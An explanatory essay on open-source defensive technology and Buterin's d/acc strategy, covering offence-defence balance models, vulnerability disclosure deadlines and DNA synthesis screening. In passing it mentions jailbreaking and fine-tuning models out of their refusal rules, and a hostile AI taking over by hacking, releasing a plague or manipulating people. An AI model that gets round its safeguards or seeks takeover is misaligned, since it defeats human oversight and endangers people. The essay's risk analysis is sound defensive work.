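# Open-source defensive technology against existential and catastrophic risks

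## What the strategy is and where it came from

Open-source defensive technology is a strategy for reducing the worst risks humanity faces. Its supporters build tools that protect people, publish the designs so that anyone can use and check them, and try to put the tools in place before a disaster. The best-known supporter is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. On 13 March 2026, in a post explaining how his views differ from those of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit he once funded, Buterin named the tools he would rather see built. CoinCentral's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* lists better cybersecurity, secure computing hardware and pandemic detection, all meant to make societies more resilient to global threats. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) adds air filtration, and reports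 that he wants the designs published so that the whole world benefits and no single actor gains undue control.

### Basic terms

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, argues that even an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would leave islands of civilisation to rebuild from, whereas a hostile superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at almost every intellectual task) might leave no survivors. A pandemic detector or a secure chip therefore mostly reduces catastrophic risk, but it can also reduce existential risk if it blocks a route that a hostile AI would need.

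Software is open source when its developers publish it under a licence that lets anyone inspect, use, change and share it. Open hardware extends the same permission to design files, such as the layout of a chip or the plans for an air sensor. However, a device's owner cannot tell from a published design whether the chip inside matches it. In a 2025 essay that ChainCatcher reposted, Buterin therefore asks for software, hardware and biotechnology to be both open, including a free licence, and verifiable, ideally by the end user.

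Some protective measures keep a dangerous capability out of people's hands, and others help people survive its use. The first kind includes guards that make AI models and DNA-synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. Buterin calls these guards "a very fragile solution" in a passage quoted in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires*, since users can trick a model out of its rules (a jailbreak) or retrain it (fine-tuning). The second kind, which includes air filters and vaccines, can still help when it works only partly. A filter that catches only some of a virus lowers everyone's exposure, while a single leak can undo a ban. But survival tools help only against harms that people can live through, and somebody has to pay for them even in years when nothing happens.

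Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, illustrates the idea with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, and within a day of its sequencing a software update lets pocket air testers recognise it. Open instructions for a vaccine that any modern medical facility could make are due within weeks. Most people change nothing, because filtered and ventilated air already protects them. About 60% of people follow two rules: put on a mask when the tester beeps, and stay home after a positive test. That pushes the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1, and the outbreak dies out in two months. The 60% figure is part of the fiction and doesn't come from a model. In the story, technology and voluntary precautions end the outbreak, although nobody prevents the virus from emerging and no government orders anyone to do anything.

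### From Bostrom to d/acc

The idea that spreading the means of defence can make the world safer is very old. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and they also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and aided cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

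The modern version dates from 2002, when Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*, an earlier paper with almost the same title as the one above. Bostrom argued that if a technology promises large profits and takes no rare materials or big factories to make, some country or company will probably develop it despite a ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on microscopic machines that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity. Bostrom thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. They should slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, so that defences are in place before many independent powers can attack. Bostrom's examples in biology, which resemble Buterin's, were vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial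 drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics.

Buterin adopted the 2002 paper's reasoning about the order in which technologies should be developed, but left out most of its politics. Bostrom also favoured more surveillance, because it makes regulation easier to enforce, and wanted states to be ready, as a last resort, to use pre-emptive force against a country that went ahead with a hazardous technology without regulating it. He included superintelligence among the technologies worth having early because he thought it would help with the other dangers.

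For two decades the idea circulated mainly within a small community of researchers. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) tried to make it usable by ordinary institutions, including government research funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies. They start from the point, made in the abstract, that efforts at responsible innovation have mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. But one technology can also reduce the risk from another or be a safer replacement for it, as low-emission energy is for fossil fuels. A funder can use these interactions by changing the relative timing of the technologies in a whole portfolio. Sandbrink and colleagues also concluded that the approach may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. This is a helpful amendment to Bostrom, who preferred the defence to arrive first, though an early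 defence is still better than a late one.

Buterin's 2023 essay brought the idea to a much larger audience. It was a response to the "techno-optimist manifesto" of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which celebrated technology and markets with few reservations. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm but held that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not pick good directions automatically. He named his alternative "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. The essay divides defensive technology into four kinds:

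- Physical defence covers missile shields, but Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is the more underrated part. Most deaths from a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so tools that let people live without long supply chains would save lives, and they are hard to turn into weapons.
- Biological defence covers air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, early detection and vaccines that local facilities can make.
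- Cyber defence deals with attacks where reasonable people readily agree on who the attacker is, such as a break-in to someone's digital wallet. Hardened operating systems, security chips in phones and cryptography belong here.
- Information defence deals with cases where people disagree about who is attacking whom, such as misinformation. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that displays corrections when users from different political camps approve of them.

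Buterin describes d/acc as largely a rebranding of differential technology development, with more weight on liberal and democratic values. That added weight comes from his argument that places that are easy to defend can sustain free institutions. He contrasts mountainous Switzerland with the open Eurasian steppe. On this view, technology could make every place easier to defend. But the examples are few and hand-picked, and mountainous Afghanistan is a counterexample, so they illustrate the argument more than they support it.

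80,000 Hours noted in its 2024 interview with Buterin that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a programme for defensive projects inspired by his essay. In his January 2025 follow-up, Buterin tied the agenda more closely to AI. He argued that a hostile AI might take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people, and he matched these threats with cyber, biological and information defence. The priorities of March 2026 are narrower. The reported list omits information defence, and secure hardware, one item among many in 2023, has moved to the front.

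### The argument in five premises

Taken together, these works contain an argument that a reader can accept or reject piece by piece.

1. Dangerous capabilities will spread. Bans leak, and built-in refusals give way to determined users. Buterin estimates that whatever a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably do five years later. Testing this premise means finding out how long restrictions on AI and biotechnology actually hold, and how much the delay is worth.
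2. Some technologies help protectors more than attackers. Buterin admits that the sorting will be imperfect and that a technology's role can change over time. The premise needs a criterion that works case by case, and then evidence from software, chips and disease control that real tools meet it.
3. Markets produce too little of this technology. Bostrom calls the reduction of existential risk a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid. Open tools have a further handicap, since a seller who gives up central control also gives up many of the usual ways to charge. Here the test is practical: whether donors, governments and users keep such projects funded and staffed for decades.
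4. Openness spreads the tools and lets rivals trust them. A country can adopt a rival's air sensor or chip more easily if its own engineers can inspect it. Against this stands whatever attackers learn from the same publication. The premise also fails wherever users cannot check that the object they hold matches the published design.
5. Protection that needs no ruler is safer than protection that does. An authority strong enough to keep everyone safe may abuse its power or make one mistake on everyone's behalf. This premise faces its hardest test in superhuman AI, where scattered defenders might simply lose.

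The first three premises could also justify a secret government programme. A health ministry that stockpiles patented vaccines and keeps its sensor designs secret is doing differential technology development, and this is consistent with Bostrom's paper. Only the fourth premise supports publication, and only the fifth rules out a central authority as the protector. Someone who doubts the last two can still have good reason to fund pandemic detection.

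The strategy also depends on having enough time, which none of the five covers. A defence that is possible, open and well funded is useless if it arrives after the attack. Buterin wrote in 2025 that the most compelling criticism of his first essay concerned timing. Critics supposed that AI might match humans in general ability within three years and become superintelligent in another three, which would be too soon to rebuild the world's software and ventilation. He partly agreed and proposed two measures, which he described as stopgaps to give the defences more time: legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, a means of temporarily shutting down most of the world's industrial AI hardware.

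### Three rival positions

The 2025 essay locates d/acc by dropping one of its commitments at a time and looking at what remains.

Without its preference for defence, the strategy would be general acceleration, which the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement promotes. Buterin has some sympathy for e/acc. He thinks, for example, that drug regulators count the deaths from a failed trial but overlook the far larger number from a delayed cure. But he objects that faster progress in everything includes faster progress in weapons, and that supporting this requires confidence that the strongest power will reliably be good. Spreading power widely does not solve the problem if attack is easier than defence, because the result is either a constant risk of catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never steps down. In April 2026, Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, on whether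 anyone can or should steer AI progress, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026).

Dropping acceleration from the strategy would mean slowing technology down. Buterin objects that delay leads to more deaths, because growth and medicine have done so much good, and that without a global enforcer, the country that cheats will pull ahead. He accepts that restraint works in some cases, and cites nuclear non-proliferation "so far". The line between d/acc and slowing down is also blurry. One of the 2023 essay's main examples of people deliberately steering technology is the recovery of the ozone layer, which relied on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that restricts chemicals. The essay also reports nine small online polls about advanced AI, and in each, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly for any single group. Buterin's followers are not a representative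 sample of the public, but the polls show that even an audience friendly to technology may fear concentrated power more than delay.

The third alternative keeps defence and speed but accepts central control for the sake of safety. Its extreme form is universal surveillance, with a wearable device on every person. Milder forms include secrecy about vaccines and licences that leave advanced AI to a few companies. Buterin objects that the danger often comes from the centre. He cites the disputed possibility that government-funded virus research caused the Covid pandemic, and the years the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any AI safety law, although he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI disaster.

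In late 2026 this last disagreement became the main one. The essayist Scott Alexander had defended a "Plan C", in which safety-minded AI companies race ahead, pause near the dangerous threshold, and use their lead to make one AI safe before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) with a distinction from Alexander's earlier writing. A symmetric weapon, such as violence, works equally well for good and bad people, while an asymmetric one, such as honest argument, works better for the good. Buterin thinks Plan C betrays the ideal of relying on asymmetric weapons. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also summarises his argument that if several laboratories each adopted the plan, each would look dangerous to the others, and an arms race would follow.

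The alternative that EconoTimes attributes to Buterin combines distributed defences, cryptographic checks, cross-border oversight and public access to AI models. Cross-border oversight needs some shared authority, so the fifth premise is less absolute in practice than it sounds. Public access to models is a much bigger request than public access to air-filter designs, because the same model can help an attacker. A reader can support open sensors, chips and security tools and still want the most capable AI models kept closed.

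## How to judge whether a technology favours defenders

The case for open defence assumes that some technologies help protectors more than attackers. Anyone deciding what to fund needs a way to recognise them. A tool's stated purpose is a poor guide, because a program that finds flaws in software is useful to the company that wrote the software and also to a thief. Five questions work better:

1. If both sides have the tool, who gains more?
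2. Does that advantage last as both sides spend more?
3. Does each adopter gain alone, or must nearly everyone adopt it first?
4. What does it reveal to attackers?
5. Whose power could it entrench?

A tool can do well on most of these and still be a mistake because of one.

### How spending changes the balance

Scholars of war have long compared the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing one, a comparison they call the offence-defence balance. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann measure the balance in land war by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defence worth $1 million, the balance favours the defender.

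Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio is not a fixed property of a weapon and can change as both sides spend more. If a country walls off only half its border, an attacker can go round the end, so doubling the spending to complete the wall far more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian frontier uncovered, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

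Their main modern case is the search for software vulnerabilities. Suppose a system contains N flaws. An attacker spends effort A looking for them and a defender spends effort D, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Any flaw that the defender finds is useless to the attacker. What the attacker wants is a "zero-day", a flaw that the defender has missed. The model makes three simplifying assumptions: the two sides search independently, nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and searching gets no harder until the flaws run out. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the expected number of zero-days is:

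A × (N − D) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
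| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As both search more, the attacker gets more zero-days until each side finds half the flaws. Beyond that point the attacker gets fewer, and it gets none if the defender finds every flaw. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs 2 units of effort if the defender puts in 5, but 10 units if the defender puts in 9.

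Giving both sides a better search tool is like having both search harder. Giving everyone a mediocre scanner could therefore make software less safe, while giving everyone an excellent one could make it much safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that if both sides run similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders because a flaw that both find is no use to the attacker. But programmers keep writing new flaws, so defenders reach the bottom of the table only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

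Four conditions are together enough to produce this pattern, though it can also arise without them. A funder can check them for other tools:

- Full protection at any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough money, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less money, some points stay open.
- One open point is enough for a serious attack, and with no open points the attack fails.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. As both sides spend more, the number of missiles that get through rises. The defender can't fix this by launching huge numbers of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

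Even in software, the first condition holds less reliably than the model suggests. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) notes that a repair that stops the original attack may fail against a later one. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until the repair is running on their machines, which can take a long time.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest that defenders have a better chance of guarding the routes by which germs reach people than of preparing a vaccine for every germ. There is no known limit to the germs an attacker might build, while the routes are far fewer. Filtering the air helps guard one of them whatever the germ is, though it only reduces exposure.

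The first large real-world test of whether AI favours defenders in software came in 2026. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of big US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms mainly with Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of these firms' disclosed flaws within a month. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

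This is good news for defenders, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell because more flaws were disclosed, so the result is stronger evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers than that attacks became rarer. It also does not show who gains when both sides have the tool, because Anthropic deliberately gave it to only one side.

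### Who must adopt a tool, and what it gives away

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) breaks the path to harm from AI into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. This breakdown can be used to work out which steps a tool acts on. Restrictions on AI act on development and spread. What the paper calls adaptation takes both as given and acts on the later steps.

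Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its secrets. Bernardi and colleagues divide the company's possible responses into avoidance, defence and remedy. It can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details (avoidance). It can train staff to spot fake emails and let very few people open sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful thief learns less (remedy). Bernardi and colleagues use "defence" much more narrowly than Buterin, who uses it to cover all three.

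The scheme is useful to funders because it requires someone to state what must already have gone wrong before a tool helps, and who must then act. An air filter can prevent the first infections after a pathogen is released, and it protects the people in one room even if no other building has one. A sewage monitor helps only after people are ill, and only if somebody acts on the warning. Both may be worth buying, but the monitor depends on many more people acting.

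A technology that favours defenders can end up favouring attackers if attackers adopt it faster. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) includes an illustrative model in which AI speeds up attackers, with and without a matching speed-up for defenders. Successful attacks rise disproportionately when only the attackers speed up. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes under-resourced organisations with old computer systems, which face stronger attackers but can't absorb AI defences. Free tools would not fully solve this, because the organisations would still need staff to run them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that AI agents can also attack the many niche and custom systems that were previously not worth a human hacker's time.

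The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, warns that developing AI to counter AI threats may also speed up offensive abilities. For example, vulnerability detectors can help attackers find a way in, and systems for analysing large streams of government data could enable surveillance. The report cites a study that found that attackers have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may widen it. It also finds little evidence about which protective measures work, so funders often have to guess at both the benefit and the harm.

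Timing can partly solve this problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that for dual-use abilities such as finding software flaws, a key question is whether defenders can use them before harmful uses spread. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders could use the best AI systems, which are ahead of the widely available ones, to repair flaws before attackers with weaker systems find them. Project Glasswing did roughly this. But giving defenders a head start requires withholding the tool from everyone else for a while, so the strategy's aims of openness and favouring defenders can conflict.

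### Whose status quo?

The blog post *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises a more basic objection, that defensive technologies all preserve the status quo. They keep things working as intended, warn of disruptions, or help people return to normal afterwards. Almost everyone wants this kind of protection against fires and epidemics. But when people disagree about whether the existing order deserves protection, a defensive tool helps those who want to preserve it.

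The post's best example is research on making AI models resist jailbreaks, which is standard safety work. A dictator could install such models on every computer to monitor what citizens do online, and better research would make the models harder for citizens to trick. Anyone who publishes the research has no practical way to keep it from the dictator.

Buterin argues that free institutions do best where defence is easy. In a passage quoted in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, he prefers tools that "armor the sheep" to tools that "hunt down all the wolves". An air filter is a good example of the first kind, because it cleans the air for dissidents as effectively as for officials and doesn't help officials find dissidents.

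The reply works for tools that protect their holders against everyone, including the state. It fails for the dictator's jailbreak-proof model, because the government controls that model and uses it to protect itself against citizens. Whether a tool risks entrenchment therefore depends on who controls it once it is in use, which an open licence doesn't determine. According to the post, releasing a risky defensive tool can still be right, for example if it would protect a great many people and its misusers could harm relatively few.

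The post also objects that protection can make its owner more willing to fight. A country with better bunkers might start more wars, or its enemies might attack before the bunkers are finished. The post considers a possible fix, bunkers that destroy themselves if their owner starts an illegitimate war, but concedes that hardly anyone would accept them.

The best reply is *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024), which models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacks are hard and modest forces deter them. However, the relationship is U-shaped. States do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to keep the peace and the wars that do break out are large. A large advantage for attackers is less bad, because although war is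 likely, it tends to be short and limited.

This supports strong defence as a goal, but it doesn't show that every step towards it helps. A tool that shifts the balance from strongly to moderately favouring attackers could leave both states worse off. The model is also about armies, so it has little bearing on terrorism or accidental epidemics, where there is no rival state to provoke.

Publication helps with the bunker problem because it lets the rival build the same protection. The benefit is clearest in biology. A state that secretly holds the only vaccine against its own engineered virus has reason to feel safe releasing it, and an open vaccine design removes that advantage. Publication helps much less with protection against nuclear retaliation. If two nuclear powers each come to believe they could survive the other's response, the fear that restrains them both weakens.

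### Can strength in one field make up for weakness in another?

The test so far applies to one tool at a time, but a society faces many kinds of attack at once. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin responded to an argument from the computer scientist Wei Dai, who expects AI to speed up research in every field. Dai argues that if even one of those fields turns out to favour attackers, that could destabilise the world or cause human extinction.

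Buterin answered that one offence-dominant field is not fatal by itself, because defence-dominant fields can compensate. He noted that cannons made castles useless, yet it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. The example is weak because nobody knows how to shield cities reliably from nuclear weapons. Nuclear states deter each other largely by threatening retaliation, which is not a defence in the relevant sense. Strong defences in one field also don't necessarily protect against attacks in another; secure computers, for example, don't stop a biological virus.

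Whether better defence in one field can make up for weak defence in another depends on whether an attacker must succeed in both fields or only one. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into a laboratory's computers and a 50% chance of spreading a virus, and that the two are independent. If the attacker needs the laboratory's computers to make the virus, the attack has a 5% chance of success, and computer security that cuts the break-in chance to 1% lowers this to 0.5%. If either attack would be a disaster by itself, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%, and the same improvement in security lowers it only to 50.5%.

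Buterin gave a better example later in the interview, when he said that fixing cybersecurity would undercut the whole class of AI-takeover scenarios in which the AI hacks things. Those attacks depend on hacking. However, a terrorist group with its own laboratory does not need to hack anything, and a sufficiently capable AI might find another way to take over. His claim therefore holds for some attacks but is not a general answer to Dai. Once a biological attack is the easiest remaining option, spending more on computer security does little to protect against attackers who can carry one out.

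Defence may well remain weaker in biology than in software. Buterin imagined an extremely capable bug finder that everyone could use. Developers would run it before releasing anything, so software would probably end up with no bugs (the last row of the table above). His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, observed that this works because programmers can change software almost at will, whereas nobody can rewrite the human body to remove a weakness. They agreed that generic protection such as air purification might narrow the gap, though neither was sure by how much.

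### Three tools, three answers

The answers to the five questions differ for a vulnerability scanner, a machine that reads the genetic material in wastewater, and a chip whose owner can check that it matches its published design. The answers below are judgements that better evidence could change.

| Question | Vulnerability scanner | Wastewater sequencer | Inspectable chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains more if both sides have it? | Depends on how good it is and who repairs faster | Defenders, since sewage data offers an attacker little | Whoever owns the device, including criminals |
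| Does the gain last as spending rises? | Attackers may gain first and defenders later | Probably, though unfamiliar germs stay harder to spot | Yes, if checking improves faster than methods of hiding changes |
| Does each adopter gain alone? | Partly, since most software relies on other people's code | Partly, since an early warning is worth most to places not yet hit | Largely, if the rest of the device is sound |
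| What does it reveal? | Flaws that nobody has repaired yet | Which places and germs the system watches | Weak points in the design |
| Whom could it entrench? | Firms that get access first | Authorities that hold the data, if they misuse it | Whoever controls which software the chip will run |

The scanner is the most dangerous of the three to release carelessly. It is worth funding if the same budget pays for people to repair what it finds and defenders can use it first. The sequencer passes only if someone has agreed in advance how to respond to its alarms, even though it looks clearly defensive. It also needs to look for unfamiliar threats. Buterin noted that monitors already tuned to the Covid virus would work much better against a modified version of it than against an arbitrary new plague.

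Whether the chip favours defenders depends on who holds its keys. If owners choose what software it runs, it protects them against their suppliers and governments as well as against thieves. If a government or manufacturer chooses, the same chip can stop owners from removing surveillance software, even if they can inspect the chip.

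## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Developers of most defensive tools can publish some parts and withhold others, so asking whether a tool should be open is usually too coarse. They can decide separately about the tool's design, the data it relies on, its findings and, if it runs on an AI model, access to that model. For example, the maker of an inspectable chip can publish the whole layout and still keep the keys secret.

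| Part of the tool | What openness buys | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Design, such as source code or a chip layout | Anyone can check, build and adapt the tool | Hints on how to get round it |
| Data, such as a list of dangerous DNA sequences | Outsiders can reproduce results and notice gaps | Sometimes the hazard itself |
| Findings, such as unrepaired software flaws | People at risk can protect themselves | A list of targets, until someone repairs them |
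| Access to the AI model | Defenders can use it privately and nobody can cut them off | The same abilities for attackers |

Most arguments for openness concern the first row, and most arguments for secrecy concern the other three.

### What an open design is good for

Buterin makes his fullest case for openness in *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*, an essay from September 2025. The "full stack" is every layer of a device, from the chip up to the app. He argues that people who distrust each other can all know that a system is secure if its design is open and they can check that the device matches the design. A Chinese hospital could then check for itself that an American air sensor contains no hidden microphone.

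Openness also lets local groups adapt a tool and prevents a supplier from cutting them off. Buterin's example is Covid vaccines, which reached rich countries first partly because only a few places could run the proprietary manufacturing processes. Publishing those processes would have removed one obstacle to making the vaccines elsewhere, though other countries would still have needed factories.

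Cryptographers have a much older argument for open designs. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak when enemies capture machines or bribe staff, and a stolen design can take years to replace, far longer than a stolen key. A secret design may still slow an attacker, but under Kerckhoffs's principle a cipher's security should not depend on that secrecy.

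Buterin himself raises airliners as a counterexample, since flying is extremely safe even though manufacturers keep much of their design proprietary. But aviation has two advantages that most digital technology lacks. Regulators can examine unpublished designs, and a crash is nearly impossible to hide, so investigators learn from each one. A back door in a chip can go unnoticed for years, and a country that distrusts the manufacturer will probably distrust the manufacturer's regulator too. Openness therefore matters most where failures are hard to see and users don't trust the same regulator.

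Publishing a design doesn't mean that anyone will examine it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its Claude models to find and report 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. The code was already public, but either nobody had noticed these flaws or nobody had reported them.

Open designs can also end up in closed products. A permissive licence lets a company improve open code and keep the improvements secret. A "copyleft" licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. Buterin long preferred permissive licences but came out for copyleft in July 2025, as The Block's *Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin advocates for 'copyleft' software publishing* (2025) reports. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin advocates copyleft to counter tech monopolies*, he argues that open source is now mainstream, so there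 is less need to attract companies with permissive terms. He also argues that his own industry, cryptocurrency, has become more competitive, so goodwill alone no longer keeps code public. Finally, he worries about concentrated power. If a leading company gets more than proportional returns from each further advantage, it can use everyone's open work, share nothing and extend its lead.

Copyleft suits a strategy that aims to avoid concentrating power, but it only restrains people who fear a lawsuit. A licence can discourage a company from free-riding, but it will not stop a criminal or a hostile state. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's AI models although the licence forbade military use.

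### How long to keep a flaw secret

Someone who finds a vulnerability in another organisation's software can publish it immediately, but then attackers learn about it too. They can instead tell only the developer, who may ignore the report. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and sets a date for making it public.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. If they meet the deadline, the team waits up to another 30 days so that users can install the repair. Under a trial announced in Willis (2025), the team also tells the public, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product has it and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. The trial is meant to shorten a delay early in the patch lag, the time between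 finding a flaw and getting the repair onto the machines that need it. A chip supplier may write a repair long before the phone makers that use the chip pass it on, and with early notice those phone makers know to ask for it.

Willis expects the notices to give attackers no real help. That was a reasonable judgement in 2025, but AI has since made searching much easier, and an attacker with a good AI scanner benefits from knowing which product to scan. The benefit is probably small for famous products, which attackers would search anyway, and larger for obscure ones.

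AI has also weakened the case for long deadlines, such as 90 days, because similar tools tend to find the same flaws. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports a recommendation that researchers push for shorter deadlines, because whoever finds a flaw is probably no longer the only person who knows about it. As the headline indicates, a patch can also reveal a flaw, since attackers can study what changed.

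Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* adopts much shorter deadlines for flaws that the company reports from 1 January 2027:

| Situation | Target |
|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | 30 days |
| Any other flaw | 45 days |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days |
| Full technical details | Usually 30 days after a repair is available |

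A developer who is making progress can ask for two more weeks, or one more week if attacks are under way. Until the end of 2026, Anthropic's deadline is 90 days.

The shorter deadlines could backfire if nobody has time to write the repairs. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November, it knew of repairs for only 629, or about one in eight. Some of the reports were recent, and some projects may have made repairs without telling Anthropic. Even so, strictly applying a 30-day deadline to a backlog like this would publish many flaws that attackers could use. A deadline puts pressure on a company that is ignoring a report, but it doesn't help an unpaid volunteer who lacks the time to write a repair. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with each project before sending many reports, and will include a suggested repair where it can. The new deadlines will probably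 work only if it does both.

Disclosure deadlines make much less sense for biological weaknesses than for software flaws. *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, an essay by a software engineer who moved into biosecurity, explains why the two fields differ. A software flaw usually has a vendor who can fix it, and users often have easy ways to protect themselves in the meantime. With a biological weakness there is no vendor, a specific remedy can take years, a general one may be impossible, and precautions can be enormously expensive. Publishing a way to make a virus more dangerous therefore doesn't put pressure on anyone who could fix the problem. The engineer regrets the need for secrecy, because it slows research and makes priorities harder to set, but concludes that the field's caution is about right.

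### Open software with restricted data

DNA synthesis screening shows how a tool can be open in one part and closed in another. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies. Someone trying to build a pandemic virus could do the same, so many companies screen orders against a list of dangerous sequences. The screening software itself can be open. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists one free, open-source program, the Common Mechanism, alongside commercial products. *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler, 2024) presents it as a baseline that could help more countries adopt screening.

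Publishing the list is more dangerous than publishing the software. A full list with notes on what makes each sequence harmful could guide attackers, and knowing exactly what the software looks for would help someone evade it. But a company can't screen for sequences it doesn't know unless someone else does the comparison, and sending every order to a central office for that purpose would expose customers' trade secrets.

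Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe a cryptographic way round this. Their free system, SecureDNA, works as follows:

1. The DNA company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces.
2. It scrambles each piece with the help of several key servers, which never see what the piece contains. No single server holds the whole key.
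3. It sends the scrambled pieces to a database, which holds the dangerous sequences scrambled in the same way and looks for exact matches.
4. The database reports any match and signs a dated record of the check. If there is a match and the customer has no authorisation, the company refuses the order.

The key servers limit how fast anyone can submit pieces, so an attacker can't uncover the list by trying every possible sequence. They also renew their shares of the key regularly, so a thief would have to break into several servers before the next renewal.

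This follows Kerckhoffs's advice closely, since the designers have publicly explained how the system works and rely on a key they can change. The list is a different sort of secret, because if an attacker learns that a particular sequence is dangerous, changing the key will not undo that.

SecureDNA also qualifies Buterin's argument about distrust. Baum and colleagues tested it on 67 million letters of DNA made by providers in the United States, Europe and China. Companies in rival countries can therefore share a tool without seeing all of it, if cryptography protects their secrets and they have some other evidence that the tool works. Blind testing can provide some of that evidence. Since August 2025 the US standards agency NIST has run a monthly exercise with IBBIS (the nonprofit behind the Common Mechanism), SecureDNA and the research organisation MITRE. DNA providers receive 1,000 sequences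 and decide which to flag. They are graded on 400 of these, 200 that they should flag and 200 that they should let through.

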